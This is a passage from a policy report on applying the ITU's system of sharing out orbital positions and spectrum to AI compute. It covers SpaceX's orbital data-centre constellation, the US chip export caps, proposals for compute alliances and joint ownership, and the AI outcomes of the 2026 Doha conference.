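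Orbit is attractive because sunlight is almost continuous in some orbits and would power the chips without drawing on electricity grids. Cooling is harder, because in a vacuum the satellites can lose heat only by radiating it away. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, quoted in ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), cites this problem and calls SpaceX's plan "a fantasy". Other companies are making similar plans. Starcloud, for example, has applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites, according to comments by the American Astronomical Society (2026).

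SpaceX must have one Starmind satellite in operation by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by November 2035, 50% by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040. The shares and the intervals of seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years match those in Resolution 35, but the FCC counts from its approval and the ITU from the date of the filing. The schedule is more lenient than the FCC's long-standing rule for constellations, which required half the satellites within six years of approval and the rest within nine.

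Even so, SpaceX would have to add 400,000 satellites between the 2035 and 2038 deadlines, an average of 365 a day. Over the following two years, the average would rise to about 685 a day. If SpaceX falls far short, Starmind will have been largely a paper constellation, though it may matter less to competitors than an ordinary one would because it uses so little radio.

SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that it sought no exclusive rights to spectrum or orbits and that the system would rely "almost entirely" on laser links between satellites, which it said pose no risk of interference. Radio is only for backup and emergencies. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* gives the permitted frequencies as 18.8–19.3 GHz towards the ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz towards the satellite. SpaceX may use them to track and control its satellites, but not for routine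 data.

The laser links fall outside the Radio Regulations, which define radio waves as electromagnetic waves below 3,000 GHz. Communications lasers commonly use a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, which is a frequency of about 193,000 GHz. ITU members agreed in 2002 that future conferences could consider rules for frequencies above 3,000 GHz. A conference in 2012 examined laser links through open air and space and left them unregulated.

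There was little technical reason to do otherwise. A laser sent through a 10 cm telescope has a beam about a thousandth of a degree wide, by the same rule that gives the width of a dish's beam. After 1,000 km the beam is still less than 20 metres across, so it is unlikely to strike another operator's receiver by accident. Lasers therefore cause almost none of the mutual interference that gives states a reason to obey the ITU.

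The ITU therefore has direct authority only over Starmind's backup radio links. The United States must file these links with the ITU and coordinate them with earlier systems, and Resolution 35 applies to the recorded constellation. The ITU could reduce or cancel the radio entry, but it could not order satellites out of orbit. Losing ITU recognition would have little effect on SpaceX, because the FCC has already denied Starmind protection from other operators' interference and requires SpaceX to stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

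The ITU has more control over orbital data centres indirectly, through Starlink. Under SpaceX's application, the data-centre satellites would send their traffic by laser to Starlink satellites, which would exchange it with ground stations by radio. Those radio links need recognised frequencies, but the ITU regulates only the signal and has no say over what it carries, so traffic from an orbital data centre has the same status as a video call.

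Amazon and Viasat, which both run satellite networks, and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject Starmind. The astronomers object that the satellites would be larger, brighter and more numerous than existing ones, and would stay visible for longer in the night sky. According to Smith, the FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The ITU can't address the astronomers' objection either, because its rules protect certain frequencies for radio astronomy but don't cover sunlight reflected into optical telescopes.

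Countries in the Global South have an older complaint about latecomers' access to spectrum, which now extends to physical space. Whoever controls the frequencies effectively controls access to the geostationary ring, but a million satellites in low orbit would raise the risk of collision for everyone who arrives later, whatever frequencies they use. Even a generous reservation of spectrum in 2027 would not guarantee these countries a safe place to fly their satellites, because no ITU rule limits how many satellites one state may license at a given altitude.

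## Applying the ITU model to AI compute, 2023 to 2026

Most people who cite the ITU in debates about AI are interested in its standards or its worldwide membership, and few in how it allocates orbital positions. Crowcroft and Nakib, in *Towards International Governance of AI?*, list spectrum allocation and orbits among worldwide regimes, alongside nuclear weapons, air and sea traffic, and recombinant DNA. They do not recommend copying any of these regimes, and they think rules for ordinary material goods do not suit AI. One of their suggestions is a tax on the capital value of AI systems, which a company might pay by offering free services.

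*International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions, mentions that states could extend the AI work of existing bodies, including the ITU and the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation. The ITU's AI work consists mainly of standards, advice and training. The review also cautions that proposals based on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed since.

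People who want a treaty on compute usually take nuclear arms control as their model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Belfield for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Enhancing global AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, comes closer to the ITU model. It proposes a consortium open to all countries, which might lead to an organisation that manages access to compute. That organisation would aim to keep large amounts of compute from malicious or careless developers, but it would not give each country a fair share.

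Sharing out compute as the ITU shares out orbital positions remains a suggestion. Nobody appears to have worked out what a state would file for, who would check the filings or what a state would lose by ignoring them.

### Who has compute, and how others might get some

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, catalogued large AI supercomputers in 2025 and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of the total computing power. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that no developing country had any of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models, according to ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* concludes that most developing countries cannot hope to advance the frontier of AI in the near term.

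By 2024, advocates of compute governance were arguing that governments could steer compute towards beneficial projects and use it to monitor AI development and enforce limits. They offered a range of options, some of which still needed fundamental research, but did not propose a table of national shares.

The UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024. According to the United Nations, the fund would help countries in different regions gain a minimum capacity to adapt and build models for local needs. Part of it would be a shared pool of compute. Developers from low-income countries would receive computing time to train models, while the chips would stay in the pool.

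ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, proposes an alliance for AI compute modelled on Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries. Gavi pools demand from many countries, which gives manufacturers a larger, more predictable market and lowers prices. Governments pledge money for several years at a time, and a related body sells bonds backed by long-term pledges to raise cash sooner. Recipient countries pay a growing part of the cost as their economies grow. The proposed alliance would use the same methods and add regional centres that also train local engineers.

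Bargaining would probably be harder for a compute alliance than for Gavi. Gavi could offer vaccine makers a market they would otherwise have lacked, whereas AI chip makers already have customers who buy in enormous quantities. An alliance could still subsidise its members, but it would have to keep paying, because chips use a lot of electricity and newer chips soon outperform them.

A 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, part of the think-tank network that advises the G20, also favours shared regional facilities, since most countries cannot afford large investments of their own. It recommends combining these facilities with open software and stronger competition policy, because it attributes part of the high price of compute to the small number of suppliers.

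Compute could also be allocated through a market. In 2025, Auctionomics announced that it would work with the trading firm OneChronos to create a market for computing time on AI chips. Auctionomics was co-founded by Paul Milgrom, an economist who helped design the US spectrum auctions. Small buyers could use such a market to find spare capacity, but it would still favour whoever can pay most, which is also the objection to auctioning orbital positions.

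### The American export caps of 2025

The closest thing to national allotments of compute came from a single government. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule let eighteen allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, buy American AI chips with few restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country had a combined cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 through 2027.

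Under the rule, a chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can carry out per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,830. The cap therefore came to almost 50,000 H100s per country. A government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward the cap, and large data-centre companies could apply for separate authorisations.

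India and Iceland had the same basic cap, much as countries of very different sizes received one position each in the ITU's plans. But the cap was only a ceiling, and no manufacturer had to reserve chips for either country. The capped countries also had no vote on the rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. No state can cancel the ITU's plans alone. The episode showed that a government that controls the supply of chips can write national quotas for them, but the quotas ended too early to show whether it could enforce them.

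### Where compute differs from orbit

Rao and Szumilo call the geostationary orbit a governed common-pool resource, meaning that users share it under common rules. The orbit is natural and has no owner, whereas AI chips are manufactured goods that someone already owns. A treaty that gave Kenya a share of the chips already in use would require taking them from a company or paying for them.

Supporters of sharing can reply that satellites are private property too, and that the ITU regulates how their owners use them without taking them away. States could regulate the sale or use of chips in the same way. Crowcroft and Nakib suggest another reply when they compare AI companies that train on public data to the landlords who enclosed common land. If the comparison holds, the public has a claim to some of the proceeds, but this doesn't establish that each country has a claim to chips.

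The supply of compute also grows much faster than the capacity of the orbit. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, quarterly sales of computing power grow sixteenfold in three years, and a fixed allotment of today's chips falls to a sixteenth of its original share. Planners would therefore have to reserve a percentage of the supply rather than a number of chips.

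Growth in chip production could make a reservation easier to negotiate, because the reserved share could come from future chips and nobody would have to give up a chip already in use. States reached their 1988 compromise on fixed satellite links in a similar way, by reserving bands that early users hardly needed. The parallel is imperfect because the largest AI companies are also competing for next year's chips.

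The greatest difference is that interference between satellites harms both operators, while two data centres can run side by side without interfering with each other. When one company buys more chips, others may pay more or wait longer, but the buyer's chips work just as well. A state that ignored an international register of compute would therefore suffer no technical penalty.

The best reply is that shared safety risks could give rival states a common interest in limits, as radio interference does in the ITU. If a badly controlled AI system could cause a catastrophe anywhere, a government that let its companies build one recklessly would endanger its own citizens along with everyone else's.

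This argument has some force, but the incentive would be weaker than the one interference creates. Interference appears as soon as two transmitters conflict, and engineers can measure it and usually trace its source. Governments disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a government that fears its rivals may think it safer to stay ahead of them than to slow down. Safety is also a reason to limit compute rather than share it out, and some people who worry about safety would prefer fewer countries to have large amounts.

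Countries without much compute could accept inspections and limits on dangerous training in return for access to computing time. Most states accepted a similar bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, giving up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Including countries with little compute would give developers fewer places to move outside the agreement. But most of these countries currently lack the power and chips to attract a large project, so their consent may matter little to the leading states.

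The countries that hold most of the compute have less to gain from complying. The United States has its own reasons to accept the ITU's rules, but it would gain nothing comparable from reserving chips for other countries. In September 2026, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

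The United States depends on other countries for chips. According to ITS Rio, Asia has over 75% of semiconductor manufacturing capacity and about 90% of assembly and testing. This mutual dependence might support an agreement among the countries in the supply chain, but it gives them little reason to include other countries.

Compliance would also be hard to check. A satellite operator can detect interference with its own receivers, but a government cannot easily tell what a foreign data centre is doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, international proposals depend on tools such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a company followed the rules when training a model. Neither yet exists in a form that governments could rely on. T20 Brasil opposes devices for remote monitoring and shutdown unless states have agreed to them, because one government could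 use them to disable another country's AI systems.

### Sharing out 100 units

As a simplified example, suppose the ITU's rules applied to compute and the world had 100 units. The first state in the queue wants 75, the second wants 15 and the next ten want 1 each. The remaining 182 of the ITU's 194 members have no projects yet. The figures for the first two states roughly match the American and Chinese shares in Epoch AI's 2025 catalogue.

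| Rule | First filer | Second filer | Each of the next ten | Each of the other 182 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing order | 75 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal allotment | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 units reserved equally, 90 by filing order | 75.05 | 15.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With 10 units reserved, the two largest users lose nothing because the reserve comes entirely from the end of the queue. The ten smaller builders fall from 1 unit each to 0.05. Planners could avoid this by cutting every filing by 10%, but the first filer would then give up 7.5 units and have a strong reason to oppose the plan. Allocating by filing order would also let the first state ask for all 100 units, whether or not it could use them, a problem familiar from paper satellites.

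Compute is also harder to divide than orbit. Any orbital position can hold a complete satellite, but a small amount of compute may be too little to train a leading model. If training one took 1 unit, two states would have to combine their shares under equal allotment, and twenty would have to under the smaller reserve. A small share could still be useful for running existing models or adapting them to local languages.

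A state with a reserved share of 0.05 units would also need chips, a building and reliable electricity. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, estimates that large language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts each, while Africa generates only 3% of the world's electricity. Money is also short, and a $60 billion AI fund announced by African governments has yet to take off, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another commission for global AI governance*. Many reserved shares would therefore probably go unused, as most national allotments for fixed satellite links have.

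Leaving a reserve idle would waste more with compute than with orbital positions, because a position is as good after thirty years as on the first day, while a chip stored for a country that cannot run it is soon out of date. A compute reserve would make more sense as money, or as computing time on machines that other people use in the meantime.

States could also receive tradable permits and sell those they did not need, much as Tonga leased out orbital positions. This would give poor countries an income without requiring them to build anything. But a permit has value only if buyers cannot get chips without one. Chips do not interfere with one another as satellite signals do, so the price of a permit would depend on a global cap and on whether chip-producing states were willing to enforce it.

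### INTELSAT and joint ownership

INTELSAT, unlike the ITU, gave countries the use of actual satellites, which its members owned jointly. A country needed only a ground station.

Forethought, a research organisation, is mainly interested in how states could jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental tasks. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on AGI and prevented the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Giving poor countries computing time is a much smaller aim, and members could pursue it without a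 monopoly.

A compute version of INTELSAT could put a large data centre where electricity is plentiful and give each member time on it. Members with little electricity could use it remotely. The twenty states in the example above could train one model together or take turns.

Relying on a data centre in another country carries political risk. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* records a panel discussion at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum about whether countries need their own computing infrastructure or whether remote access is enough. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that during the conflict between Iran and the United States, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the US government. The country hosting a shared data centre could similarly cut off access. Joint ownership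 would give members a vote but not control of the building or its power supply. Several centres in different countries would reduce the risk and probably raise the cost.

INTELSAT also began as an unequal partnership. Under its first agreements, in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the investment. After the permanent agreements took effect in 1973, shares followed each member's use of the system. Poor countries gained access because the United States wanted a worldwide network and was willing to lead it. Forethought links INTELSAT's privatisation in 2001 to competition and to the end of the Cold War rivalry that had motivated the United States. INTELSAT faced no competition from domestic satellite systems until the 1970s, whereas a compute consortium would have to compete with large private cloud companies from the start.

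### What ITU members agreed in Doha

The ITU itself could acquire a role in sharing out compute only if its members wanted it to have one. They had an opportunity to change its work on AI in November 2026, at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha. The conference is the agency's highest decision-making body and meets every four years. The previous one adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), for which the United States and Canada had submitted a draft.

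By 2026 the United States wanted to narrow the ITU's resolution on AI. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the US proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. African, European and Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam as a group proposed more modest changes.

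The ITU's existing work on AI had little to do with distributing hardware. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (March 2026) groups this work under solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. A separate resolution proposed by Egypt directs the agency's development arm to provide technical assistance and training, with a focus on developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

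CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that representatives of 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended the conference and 158 signed its Final Acts. According to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), the agreed priorities on AI are for the ITU to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from the technology. None of these priorities gives the ITU a role in distributing chips or computing time. The ITU has restricted access to the provisional Final Acts, so the public cannot yet see whether any of the American wording survived.
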